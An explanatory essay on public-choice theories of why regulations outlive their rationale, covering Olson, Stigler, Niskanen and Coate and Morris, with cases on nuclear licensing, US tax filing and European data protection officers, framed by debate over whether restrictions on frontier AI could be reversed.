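# Public-choice explanations of why regulations become entrenched

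## What it means for a rule to be entrenched

Public choice is the branch of economics that explains political decisions by the incentives of the people who make and influence them, such as legislators, officials, firms, unions and voters. Economists in this tradition have long asked why so many restrictions, meaning legal rules that forbid an activity or allow it only under certain conditions, stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. Their usual examples are railroads, trucking, airlines and licensed trades. The same question now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence, where people who want to halt or slow the most advanced systems disagree with their critics about whether it would be easier to undo the mistake of restricting them too much or too little.

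Supporters of restriction say that laws, unlike inventions, can be undone. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five fall in the worst class, "almost impossible", including building a catastrophically dangerous model and releasing one. This is partly because a trained model is a file, about a terabyte for the largest publicly downloadable models, and a government that had deleted every copy might still be unable to prove it to a rival. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* makes a similar point about systems already in use, and adds that a prohibition leaves people free to build such systems later if they learn to control them. Even If Anyone Builds It's *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* favours a ban on developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose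 models at a given time) and argues that the monitoring that supports the ban should end one day.

Critics doubt that the restriction would be so easy to reverse. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect". In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the policy analyst Dean Ball gave the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines, which judges a drug by its average results over a large population. Ball argued that this fits an outdated picture of disease, since one patient's cancer differs from another's and calls for a different treatment. He said the system is hard to change because many people now have a stake in it, including those who run the clinical trials. His opponent was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who wants superintelligence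 banned until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Tegmark replied that reforming the FDA is very different from shutting it down.

Tegmark's reply is fair but limited. Patients still need protection from dangerous drugs, so the reason for drug approval remains, though one way of testing may be out of date. But the supporters' slogan also has a gap. A legislature can repeal a law in the sense that it has the legal power, but the critics worry that it would not use that power, and Barnett's fifteen entries do not include the restrictions themselves.

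### A definition and a test

A rule is entrenched when it resists repeal whether or not its rationale still holds. A rationale has lapsed when the problem the rule was adopted to solve has gone, or when people have a better way to solve it. The rationale for the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American statute on home taping, nearly lapsed soon after the law was passed. Winter and Bullock mention that the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete.

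Under this definition, the test for entrenchment is whether a rule would survive if everyone, including the people who profit from it, agreed that its rationale had lapsed. Such agreement is unrealistic, but assuming it rules out honest disagreement about the facts as the reason the rule survives, which leaves interests, habits and procedures. The rule is entrenched if it would last for many years, but not if it would disappear in the next legislative session or two. If the rule has acquired a second public purpose, the test must assume everyone agrees that this purpose has lapsed too. Otherwise it would classify as entrenched some rules that people keep for good new reasons.

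Three invented cases show how it works.

A rule can be old and still justified without being entrenched. Suppose a law of 1890 forbids anyone to store explosives within 300 metres of a house. Warehouse owners dislike paying for remote depots, but the law is still justified because stored explosives are still dangerous. It is not entrenched, because if everyone came to agree that modern explosives were harmless in storage, the owners would ask for repeal and nobody would oppose them.

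Suppose a country licenses couriers of blood samples because samples spoil in badly cooled vans. Six years later, hospitals buy sealed boxes that keep blood cold in any vehicle. The forty licensed couriers agree with everybody else that the danger has gone, but they charge twice what an ordinary courier would and spend part of the difference to keep legislators' support. The licensing rule therefore stays, and it is entrenched even though it is only six years old.

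A rule can survive a repeal attempt because it is contested rather than entrenched. Suppose a government bans a pesticide, the makers bring out a new formula that half the toxicologists think is safe, and a bill to lift the ban fails by a few votes. The result looks much like the couriers' victory, but the legislators who voted no did so because they believed the worried toxicologists, and they would switch if the toxicologists came to agree that the formula was safe. The present argument over AI resembles the pesticide case because experts disagree about the danger, so a failed attempt at repeal would be weak evidence of entrenchment.

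A rule can be both justified and entrenched. If the explosives law were enforced by depot inspectors with a strong union, it might survive the end of the danger. While the danger lasted, nobody would notice that the law was entrenched as well as justified.

Lawyers use "entrenched" more narrowly, for a rule that the law itself makes hard to change, as when a constitution requires a supermajority for an amendment. Such a requirement does not by itself make a rule entrenched in the broader sense. If everyone agreed that a constitutional rule had outlived its purpose, and nobody had a stake in keeping it, the supermajority would be easy to find. A high threshold matters because it reduces the number of people needed to block repeal, so a small group with something to lose needs fewer allies.

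Regulatory capture also differs from entrenchment. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) describes the political scientists' version of capture as a process in which regulated industries gradually come to dominate the agencies that regulate them. Capture is about who controls how a rule is run, while entrenchment is about whether anyone can get rid of it. An industry that had captured its regulator might use its influence to have a rule scrapped, and the unionised depot inspectors could keep a rule in place even if every warehouse owner in the country opposed it.

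Whether a rule seems entrenched also depends on what counts as getting rid of it. Repeal lets people do what the rule restricted without asking permission. Short of that, a legislature can loosen the conditions or postpone the date they take effect. Officials can also stop enforcing a rule that stays on the books, in which case a later government can resume enforcement without a vote. These categories can overlap in practice. Keep the Future Human proposes a cap on the computation that goes into any AI output, starting at 10^27 operations and adjustable afterwards. If a regulator raised that cap a thousandfold, the law would still exist but might not constrain companies for years. Counting only full repeals therefore makes restrictions look more permanent than they are, while counting every relaxation makes them look less permanent, because loosening a rule leaves its agency, legal powers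 and statute in place, and tightening it again is usually easier than passing it afresh.

### Why a pointless rule can survive

It seems odd that a restriction would survive when everyone agrees it no longer does any good. The standard account goes back to the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explained why small groups with large stakes organise better than large groups with small ones.

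Suppose a restriction brings ten firms 1 million dollars each per year and costs ten million consumers 2 dollars each. The firms gain 10 million in total and the consumers lose 20 million, so the country is 10 million worse off. The firms' gain is a rent, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay, and it exists here because of the rule. Suppose also that 500,000 dollars of campaigning would decide whether the rule stays in force for the coming year, and that each dollar spent on either side shifts the chances by one part in 500,000.

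A dollar spent on repeal is worth 40 dollars in expected savings to the consumers as a group, while a dollar spent on defending the rule is worth only 20 dollars to the firms as a group. If each side could act as one person, the consumers would have more reason to spend, and the rule would be at risk of repeal.

Each firm or consumer decides separately whether to contribute, based on their own expected return. A firm that spends a dollar defending the rule can expect 2 dollars back from its own share of the rents, so the spending is worthwhile even if the other nine firms do nothing. A consumer who gives a dollar to the campaign against the rule can expect back only four millionths of a dollar, and she gets her 2 dollars if the campaign succeeds without her. So she keeps her money, as do the other ten million consumers. The firms also have the advantage of being few enough that their ten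 managers can meet and see who has not paid.

Most consumers will not get even that far, because they will not know the rule exists. Writing in ProMarket on the fiftieth anniversary of the field's founding article, the economist Sam Peltzman recalls that Anthony Downs called this "rational ignorance", because finding out about the rule takes more effort than it is worth to the typical consumer.

This arithmetic does not depend on the rule's rationale. The firms receive their million because the rule is in force, and they keep receiving it after the danger has passed. A restriction can therefore stay in place even when everyone agrees it is pointless.

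Groups that stand to gain from a reform do not always lobby for it. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman sat on a White House committee that wanted more competition in American rail and truck freight. Truckers and their union, who profited from the existing rules, lobbied hard against the reform, as Olson would have expected, and it failed. But the railroads and the shippers, who stood to gain, barely lobbied. The railroads were large companies, several of them going bankrupt, unlike the scattered crowd in the example with 2 dollars at stake. Peltzman argues that organised groups put effort into learning how to deal with a particular set of institutions, and a big change makes that knowledge worthless, so even a group that might do better under new rules can prefer the ones it knows. If he is right, support for an existing rule extends beyond its direct beneficiaries.

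Olson's logic also has no built-in bias towards more regulation. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, objected that public-choice writers had treated it as if it did. He argued that the theory predicts which groups will be strong but not what they will want. If the figures are reversed, so that a safety rule costs ten firms 1 million dollars each and spares ten million people 2 dollars' worth of harm each, the firms will be the ones who organise, and they will oppose a rule that is worth keeping. Kahn points to cotton and textile interests that got the standards for flammable fabrics weakened. The arithmetic therefore gives reason to expect restrictions to last only when their benefits go to a few and their costs fall on many, and anyone who predicts that a given rule will become permanent has to show that it is of that kind.

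### Stigler's question and the older answer

The economist George Stigler turned this reasoning into a theory of regulation in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace the theory to an earlier study in which Stigler and Claire Friedland looked for evidence that regulating electric utilities had lowered prices for consumers, and found none. This led Stigler to ask why regulation exists, and why it persists, if it fails at the purpose it was created for. He answered that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed and run mainly for its own benefit.

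The public-interest theory holds that governments regulate because the public demands a remedy for inefficient or unfair markets. Lancieri and colleagues associate it with the British economist Pigou, who pictured a benevolent planner correcting market failures. Posner thought the theory assumed that markets left alone are fragile and that regulating them costs next to nothing. He reasoned that if it were correct, regulation would cluster in industries with monopolies or with large side effects on outsiders. By 1974, some fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Few serious students of the subject could explain why airlines, trucks or taxis required the government to fix prices and keep newcomers out. Posner's deeper complaint was that the theory had no mechanism. Economists can explain step by step how self-interested trading leads to an efficient use of resources, but nobody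 had explained in similar detail how a public perception of the common good turns into a statute.

Stigler's theory has such a mechanism, but it explains some stages of a rule's life better than others. Posner cites railroads that backed the first Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 because price-cutting was breaking up their cartels, and AT&T, which pressed for state regulation to get rid of competitors. He concedes that other groups also supported these laws, so the cases are not decisive. Peltzman thinks that industries resist new regulation more often than they seek it, and that the theory best explains what happens once a rule is in place; it has trouble explaining how rules begin and how they end, as in the freight deregulation that Congress passed later in the 1970s and in 1980. The trouble with beginnings matters little for entrenchment, because a group can fight a new rule and still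 come to depend on it.

The two theories differ on what happens when a rule's rationale lapses. On the public-interest view, demand for the rule ends when the problem does, and legislators should repeal it once they learn the facts. On Stigler's view, the lapse changes nothing by itself. Repeal comes when the interests at stake change, because the rents have disappeared, the beneficiaries have become dispersed, or another organised group now finds the rule expensive. This can happen before the rationale lapses as easily as after.

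The contrast is less clear than this, because a more plausible version of the public-interest theory, which Posner himself describes, also allows for delay. Bargaining among many legislators is slow and difficult, so a busy legislature delegates work to agencies and stops supervising the older ones as new problems arise. An obsolete rule could therefore last for years without anybody wanting it. Posner doubted that evidence of agencies getting worse with age would distinguish this account from some versions of the capture theory. A serious attempt at repeal is more informative. If legislators have merely neglected the rule, a bill to end it should meet little resistance. If somebody's income depends on the rule, that person will oppose the bill at the hearing, most likely by arguing that the danger still exists.

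## Agencies that protect their own existence

When legislators hold a hearing on whether to keep a rule, an official from the agency that enforces it will probably attend. They will ask her whether the danger has passed, because her agency keeps the inspection records. If she says yes, the rule may be repealed and she may lose her job.

### What officials want

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of officials' motives in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968). He listed salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and the ease of running a bureau and of making changes in it. He argued that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget, so economists can treat officials as if they wanted the largest budget possible. Even an official who cares little about money and a lot about the public good needs a budget to serve the public.

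Niskanen also noticed that a bureau offers the legislature a whole year's output for a lump sum, whereas a firm would charge by the unit. The bureau can therefore make an all-or-nothing offer, as some monopolists can. In his numerical example, the first unit of a service is worth about 200 to the public and each further unit is worth 1 less, while the cost per unit starts at 75 and rises by a quarter with each unit. A competitive industry would produce 100 units, leaving consumers 5,000 better off. A budget-maximising bureau would produce about 167 units, at which point the service's total value of 19,444 equals its total cost and the public gains nothing on balance. The bureau's suppliers and specialised staff would collect 3,472 more than it would have taken to attract them, compared with 1,250 under competition.

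Niskanen concluded that consumers have little reason to defend a bureau once it leaves them no better off, even if they are the reason it exists. The pressure to continue it then comes mainly from the bureau itself and its suppliers. The suppliers' surplus is a rent, and they are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise well.

The model does not fit regulators very well. Niskanen's example of a pure bureau was the Department of Defense, which pays for most of what it does out of its own budget. A regulator's budget covers only a small part of what its rules cost, and the firms that comply pay the rest. A regulator can therefore make a rule much more demanding without asking the legislature for money, and the added cost will not appear in any appropriation.

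In a 1967 book on bureaucracy, Anthony Downs argued that to survive, a bureau must keep showing that its services are worthwhile "to some group with influence" over the resources it needs (quoted in Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016, *Does organizational adaptation really matter*). That group need not be the public, so an agency whose rule has become pointless can carry on as long as somebody influential still values it.

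### What officials control

Suppose an office of thirty inspectors licenses the couriers of blood samples from the earlier example, and a health committee asks whether sealed boxes have made the licences unnecessary. Only the office has records of spoiled samples. It can truthfully report that spoilage has fallen by 90% since licensing began, without mentioning that most of the fall came in the year hospitals bought the boxes. The political scientists Miller and Moe describe the bureau in Niskanen's model as having an effective monopoly over information about its true costs. The office has a similar monopoly over information about the danger it was set up to prevent.

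If the committee persists, the office can use its power to write rules. It might offer a cheaper licence to any van that carries sealed boxes, which would satisfy the hospitals that complained most and keep all thirty inspectors employed. Inspectors can also enforce the rules less strictly against the most vocal couriers. Each concession leaves fewer people who would push for repeal. The staff need not be acting in bad faith, since people who have spent their careers looking at spoiled blood probably believe in the licence.

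### The asymmetry of blame

Officials may also keep a restriction because they fear blame, even if their budget and jobs are safe. A regulator who decides whether to allow a product faces four possible outcomes:

| | The product is safe | The product is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | People benefit, and the regulator gets little credit | People suffer, reporters find the victims, and the public blames the regulator |
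| **Refuse** | People go without a benefit, and most of them never know it | The refusal prevents harm, though nobody can point to the people it saved |

Approving a harmful product and refusing a safe one are both mistakes, but the public usually sees only the first. Suppose a drug would save 100 lives if it is safe and kill 1,000 people if it is harmful. An official who counted all lives equally would approve it when the chance of harm was below 1 in 11, or about 9%. If she gave the lives lost through refusal only a tenth of the weight, because nobody would hold her responsible for them, she would approve it only when the chance was below about 1%.

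Suppose the estimated chance of harm is 20% at first, and experience abroad lowers the estimate to 5%. The original reason for refusing no longer holds, but the official still refuses. She faces the same choice over repeal, because an official who recommends dropping an inspection will have to answer for the next accident. A legislator who sponsors the repeal faces much the same risk.

The asymmetry weakens when people know what they are going without, as patients waiting for a particular drug do, and politicians can offset it by blaming officials for delay.

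### Finding a new purpose

Downs thought that bureaus survived by taking on new functions before the old ones ran out. A courier office, for example, might offer to check the temperature of vaccines. This mission shift gives the office a second public purpose if vaccines really do spoil in transit.

Boin and his co-authors tested whether changing their missions helps agencies survive. They followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011 and recorded each change in the purposes listed for them in the government's official manual. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and thirteen changed it at least twenty times. Overall, the changes made no clear difference to survival.

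The timing of a change mattered more. Agencies that revised their mission a year before Congress changed their law had about seven times the usual risk of termination, while those that revised it two years after a new law had about an eighth of the usual risk. The estimate for early changes rests on only about fifty cases, and an agency already in trouble might both rewrite its mission and attract legislation. Still, the result does not support the idea that officials save themselves by inventing work. Agencies seem to do better when they wait for politicians to give them a new purpose. The US AI Safety Institute changed its name in 2025 after a change of president.

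### How often agencies die

Downs and others gave government agencies a reputation for lasting forever, and Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* seemed to confirm it. Kaufman found that only 27 of the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put this at 15% of the agencies that existed in 1923, and note that Kaufman admitted his selection favoured continuity.

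The political scientist David Lewis explained in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) why Kaufman's method would miss most agency deaths. An agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950, for example, would appear in neither of Kaufman's two years. Lewis instead traced 426 agencies founded from 1946 onwards and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

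| Study | Agencies | Period | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | In executive departments, alive in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 27 (about 15%) |
| Lewis | 426 founded from 1946 | 1946–1997 | 251 (59%) |
| Boin and colleagues, New Deal study | 63 founded in 1933–1936 | To 2007 | 47 (75%) |
| Boin and colleagues, mission study | 142 independent agencies | 1933–2011 | 74 (52%) |

Lewis found that politics explained many of the terminations. An agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk more than tripled when one party had created the agency while controlling both the White House and Congress, and the other party then took both. An agency created by statute was about half as likely to end as one created by executive action.

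President Franklin Roosevelt set up the New Deal agencies during the Depression. Of those later abolished, 83% ended while his own party, the Democrats, held both the presidency and Congress. The eight relief agencies lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest, which suggests that an emergency agency can end with its emergency.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that agencies are immortal, but much weaker evidence against the claim that rules become entrenched. Lewis counted an agency as dead if it lost its name, its place in the government and some of its functions, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. He also wrote that the federal government rarely gives up an authority it has established by law. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, the new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work. Glor's (2013) review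 of mortality studies found higher average death rates in the US federal government than among private firms, but reorganisations of this kind may account for part of the difference.

If a restriction often survives the death of its agency, the agency's self-defence cannot be the main reason the restriction lasts.

### Officials who cut and politicians who pay

Some officials work to shrink their own powers. In the late 1970s the chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board pressed for an end to the airline controls that his agency ran. Niskanen's list of motives allows for this because it includes reputation and the ability to make changes, and an official can gain both by cutting the agency's powers. His claim that everything on the list rises with the budget is the weak point. He later revised it, and adambrown.info's *Niskanen bureaucrats and politicians*, a set of notes on his 1975 article,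 describes a shift to the discretionary budget, roughly what is left after the bureau has paid for its work.

Critics also objected that Niskanen had made legislators too passive. According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), he began his 1971 book with passive budget sponsors and only later let them pursue their own interests. Legislators who want to close an agency can do so quickly. The Bureau of Mines, founded to make mining safer, survived the creation of a rival safety agency in 1973. In 1995 a new Republican majority refused to fund the bureau, and it closed within three months, with the loss of more than 1,200 jobs.

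A president has a harder time closing agencies without Congress. In 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency tried to shut down several small agencies. It put nearly all the staff of AmeriCorps, which runs community service programmes, on leave. Wake Up To Politics' *DOGE's Final Failure* calls the attempt a failure.

Politicians may also have sensible reasons to keep an agency whose value they doubt. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians cannot reverse a termination and would have to pay for a replacement. A legislature that is unsure whether an agency is useless may therefore wait, and the agency will survive even if its officials do nothing to defend it.

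### The case of nuclear power

Critics of regulation often cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as an agency that stifled an industry. It opened in 1975, taking over reactor licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Requirements were already rising, partly because a federal court had ordered fuller environmental reviews in 1971. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led to stricter fire protection rules, and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to new requirements for control rooms, training and emergency planning. Owners of half-built plants had to redo finished work. The NRC also told operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, a standard with no fixed stopping point.

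This history fits the table of blame well, since accidents led to inquiries and new rules, while utilities' decisions not to build plants led to no inquiries. It fits budget maximisation less well. The NRC gets most of its money from fees on the companies it regulates, so it would have grown if the industry had. However, it charges for reviews by the hour, so slow reviews bring in more money.

The regulator's contribution to the halt in reactor construction is hard to measure. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so the rules that followed the accident cannot have caused that collapse. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, leaving utilities with more plants planned than they needed. By 1980 interest rates were in double figures, which made plants that took a decade to build especially expensive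 to finance.

These causes also multiply each other's effects. If a new rule delays a plant for two years after its owner has spent $1 billion, the interest comes to about $82 million at 4% and $254 million at 12%. There is no correct way to divide the extra $172 million between the regulator and the lender, so any estimate that assigns the regulator a precise percentage depends on an arbitrary choice.

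Later experience suggests that licensing was only part of the problem. The NRC licensed two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, but they were finished about seven years late and cost more than twice as much as expected, mostly because of design and construction problems. The NRC probably made a bad period for the industry worse and a recovery harder, but it is unlikely to have stopped reactor construction by itself.

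In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy, and cut fees for developers of advanced reactors. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 required faster licensing and a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reports a target of 18 months for approving a new reactor. Deadlines partly correct the asymmetry of blame by giving officials something to lose if they delay.

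Much of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's revision of its rules is still only a proposal. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes one proposed rule of 553 pages. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* reports that the agency had nearly finished proposing the revision by September 2026. The proposals include narrower environmental reviews and changes to a rule on radiation protection.

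The NRC's completed rules mainly affect procedure. One lets applicants use test data from the Energy and War departments' demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. Another sets timetables for contested hearings, which often used to take years, and aims to finish most in about a year. It leaves licensing standards unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A proposed rule would end a mandatory review by the NRC's advisory committee for 85 licence renewals. The deadline for comments is 17 December, according to Gayed's *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (2026).

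These changes loosen licensing rather than repeal it, since the NRC still decides who may build a reactor. They are also an imperfect test of entrenchment, because reactors can still melt down, so there is still a reason to license them.

The episode counts against the idea that an agency can hold off Congress and the president once both want change, since the NRC began rewriting its rules within about two years of the ADVANCE Act. It is harder to explain why Congress and the president took so long to want change. Murphy links the overhaul to rising demand for electricity from data centres, electric vehicles and crypto mining. If that is right, the pressure came more from new customers for power than from new evidence about safety, which is closer to Stigler's account of how rules change than to the public-interest account.

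## Constituencies that form around compliance

A restriction that outlives its agency may have defenders outside the government, most obviously the people who profit from it. Their profit does not fully explain why the restriction lasts. Farmers who are organised well enough to keep a subsidy they no longer need were presumably organised well enough to get it in the first place, and could get it tomorrow if it had never existed, so the earlier decision to adopt it makes no difference. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) raised this objection to the standard account and offered a way round it. People change what they do because of a policy, and they then have more to lose if it ends.

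### How a policy creates its own supporters

Suppose a policy costs the public 10 million dollars a year, and its beneficiaries would pay at most 6 million to obtain it. If both sides could bid, the public would win. Now suppose the government adopts the policy anyway, to deal with a temporary emergency, and the beneficiaries spend 3 million refitting their factories to suit it. When the emergency ends, they would pay up to 12 million to keep the policy for another year. The policy still costs the public only 10 million, so the beneficiaries would now win the bidding, even though the reason for the policy has gone.

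The favoured line of business earns 9 million a year more than the old one. Before refitting, the beneficiaries would have to spend 3 million to switch, so the policy is worth 6 million to them. Afterwards they have already spent the 3 million, and repeal would cost them the 9 million plus another 3 million to change back, or 12 million in total. The gap is always twice the cost of switching, which is subtracted before refitting and added afterwards.

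In this example, repeal would cost the beneficiaries 12 million in the first year and save the public 10 million, so it would be wasteful if only that year mattered. But the beneficiaries' loss includes the cost of changing back, which they pay only once, while the public saves 10 million every year. Repeal is therefore worthwhile if the policy would otherwise last more than three years.

Coate and Morris's own model is stricter than this. Their assumptions keep the beneficiary's willingness to pay below the public's cost, so the policy survives only if a policy-maker accepts money for it. The players are a single firm, the policy-maker, and citizens who bear the cost but cannot lobby. In the basic version events run in this order:

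1. The government either has the policy in the first period or does not.
2. The firm chooses between two lines of business, one of which the policy favours, and pays a switching cost if it moves.
3. At the start of the second period, the firm offers the policy-maker a contribution in return for the policy.
4. The policy-maker weighs the contribution against the loss to the country and decides.
5. The firm chooses its line of business again.

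The policy may benefit the public in the first period but does not in the second, so the reason for it is gone by the time the policy-maker decides.

One example that satisfies their assumptions is a manufacturer that earns 10 by exporting. It would earn 19 by selling at home with a tariff and 6 without one, and retooling to switch either way costs 3. The tariff costs citizens 14. The policy-maker wants a contribution of 5 for every 1 the country loses.

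| In the second period | The firm still exports | The firm has retooled |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay for the tariff | 6 | 12 |
| Country's loss from the tariff | 8 | 2 |
| Contribution the policy-maker wants | 40 | 10 |
| Outcome | No tariff | Tariff |

Retooling doubles what the firm will pay for the tariff. It also lowers the contribution the policy-maker requires to keep it, because ending the tariff would now mean the expense of retooling again. A firm that foresees this will retool if there is a tariff in the first period. It would make 25 over the two periods after paying for the machinery and the contribution, compared with 20 from exporting. Without a first-period tariff, retooling would bring only 12, so the firm keeps exporting and the policy-maker never introduces the tariff.

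The result depends on several assumptions. If switching were free, the first period would have no effect on the second. An entirely honest policy-maker would never sell the tariff, and one who cared only about money would sell it to the exporter too. Voters must not respond to the first tariff by electing somebody harder to buy. Coate and Morris also stress that citizens must be unable to organise, because an organised public could outbid the firm. If there are many firms, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the tariff can lapse even though together they would pay to keep it. A government may also replace the tariff with cash payments if those help the firms at a lower cost.

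Legislators who understand how regulations become entrenched may reject a restriction that would benefit everyone for two years because they fear it will last for twenty.

### Who lives off compliance

A rule's compliance constituency consists of people who profit because others have to obey it, unlike the manufacturer in the model, who profits from the policy directly.

In the earlier example of the blood couriers, the forty licence holders are regulated incumbents, meaning firms already in the market that have to follow the rule. The compliance constituency includes the workshop that inspects their vans' refrigeration, the lawyer who prepares licence applications, the compliance officer who keeps a courier's temperature logs, and the factory that makes the approved thermometer. Their income is a cost to the couriers, so the two groups' interests can conflict. If the government scrapped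 the inspections but kept the number of licences at forty, the couriers would be pleased and the workshop would lose business. If it kept the inspections but gave a licence to anyone who passed, the couriers would protest and the workshop would gain customers.

Members of the constituency also differ in how much they would lose from repeal. The lawyer can take other clients, and may even earn more while the rules are changing. The factory has little other use for a production line built to make one approved thermometer. Someone who bought the workshop last year, at a price that reflected its guaranteed trade, would be earning only a normal return, yet repeal would still ruin them. Gordon Tullock called this situation the transitional gains trap. Coate and Morris's theory implies that rules should last longer where people have sunk more money into them.

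### Tax returns in the United States

American tax-preparation companies are a useful test because they sell help with a legal duty. The government still needs to collect income tax, but the method may be out of date, since the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) already holds much of the information that people enter on their returns. Nextgov's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025) puts the average taxpayer's burden at 150 dollars and nine hours a year.

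In the early 2000s the Bush administration proposed a free public filing tool. The IRS instead made a deal with tax software companies (Zucker 2026, *The Future of Tax Filing*). The companies would offer free filing to a large part of the population through a programme called Free File, and the IRS promised not to create its own software. About 70% of taxpayers were eligible, but in the late 2010s only about 2% used it. The promise lasted under presidents of both parties until December 2019, ending after the news organisation ProPublica reported that companies were hiding their free versions from search engines.

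Intuit, which makes TurboTax, and its rival H&R Block later left Free File. In 2022, Congress gave the IRS $15 million to study a public alternative. The IRS piloted one, Direct File, in 12 states in 2024 and extended it to 25 states in 2025. The Treasury Department's *Report on the Replacement of Direct File* (2025) counts 140,803 accepted returns in the first season and 296,531 in the second. In the same report, the Treasury announced that the IRS would suspend Direct File and put its effort into Free File.

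The companies had fought Direct File. Their trade association's lobbyist, David Ransom, told the news site NOTUS that it was "unnecessary, costly and unauthorized". Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, reports that the two largest firms spent more than 7 million dollars on lobbying in the year Direct File ended, and that an official from the Department of Government Efficiency ordered its closure after meeting industry representatives. The spending figure may include lobbying on other issues, because federal law does not require lobbyists to break down their spending by issue (Fortune, 2023).

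There were other reasons to close Direct File. The Treasury Department complained that it handled less than 0.5% of all returns, at a cost of at least $138 per return. The National Taxpayers Union's *A better way forward on tax filing* objects that Congress had paid for a study, but the IRS had built a service. Many Republicans also disliked the government preparing tax returns, and Brookings' *The battle over Direct File* attributes their opposition to ideology as well as lobbying.

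The official cost argument against Direct File is weaker than it looks, because the 41 million dollars went largely on a new service with few users. Spread over 2.7 million returns, the number filed through Free File, the same sum would have been about 15 dollars per return, though serving more people would have cost somewhat more. Low use is also a weak reason to prefer Free File, which attracted just under 3% of eligible taxpayers in 2025, compared with about 1% for Direct File. *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general, found that 59% of the 751,000 people who registered for Direct File did not file through it. The service's managers blamed a lack of outreach and confused press coverage, including reports in February 2025 that the government had already closed it.

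Moynihan points out that online passport renewal and an improved student-aid form, also introduced in the Biden years, survived the change of president, and that neither had a powerful industry against it. This only weakly supports the lobbying explanation, since Direct File divided the parties more than either service did. The IRS's promise not to compete, which lasted seventeen years, is better evidence of the industry's strength, because one president's hostility cannot explain it.

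Smith and Zucker, who worked on Direct File, say in *Reviving Direct File* (2026) that it did not last long enough to acquire a constituency of its own. They think an earlier launch would have made it harder to cancel. Coate and Morris's model gives some reason to doubt this. Users liked the service, but they had invested almost nothing in it and could go back to commercial software the following spring. The companies that sell that software had spent decades building products and brands. A few more years would have brought Direct File more users, but they probably still would have had little to lose if it were cancelled.

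Free software alone may not threaten the industry much. In October 2026 Intuit relaunched Credit Karma Tax, which offers free federal filing however complicated the return (Bramwell 2026, *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax*). A return that the IRS had already filled in would be a greater threat, because many people would need no help with it. Smith and Zucker wanted Direct File to develop toward prefilled returns.

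### Data protection officers in Europe

European law created a profession more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires a data protection officer at public authorities and at companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. It also forbids employers from dismissing these officers for doing their job. Lawyers, trainers and consultants also earn their living from the regulation.

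Germany had required many companies to appoint data protection officers since the 1970s, so the profession there had four decades to organise. Even so, in 2019 parliament raised the threshold for appointing an officer from ten employees regularly processing personal data by computer to twenty, to spare small businesses and clubs. The officers' professional association objected. The loosening was modest, because larger employers still had to appoint an officer and the GDPR did not change. It is still a useful counterexample, because a profession that existed only because of a rule could not stop the legislature from cutting demand for its services. Unlike the citizens in Coate and Morris's model, the small firms had organisations to represent them.

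### When leniency builds the constituency

The same mechanism can also keep a restriction from returning after it is removed. Coate and Morris use it to explain how a temporary condition on a foreign loan might change a country's policy permanently. If a lender pays a government to suspend a subsidy for one period, the subsidised firm moves into other work and may then not find it worth paying to get the subsidy back.

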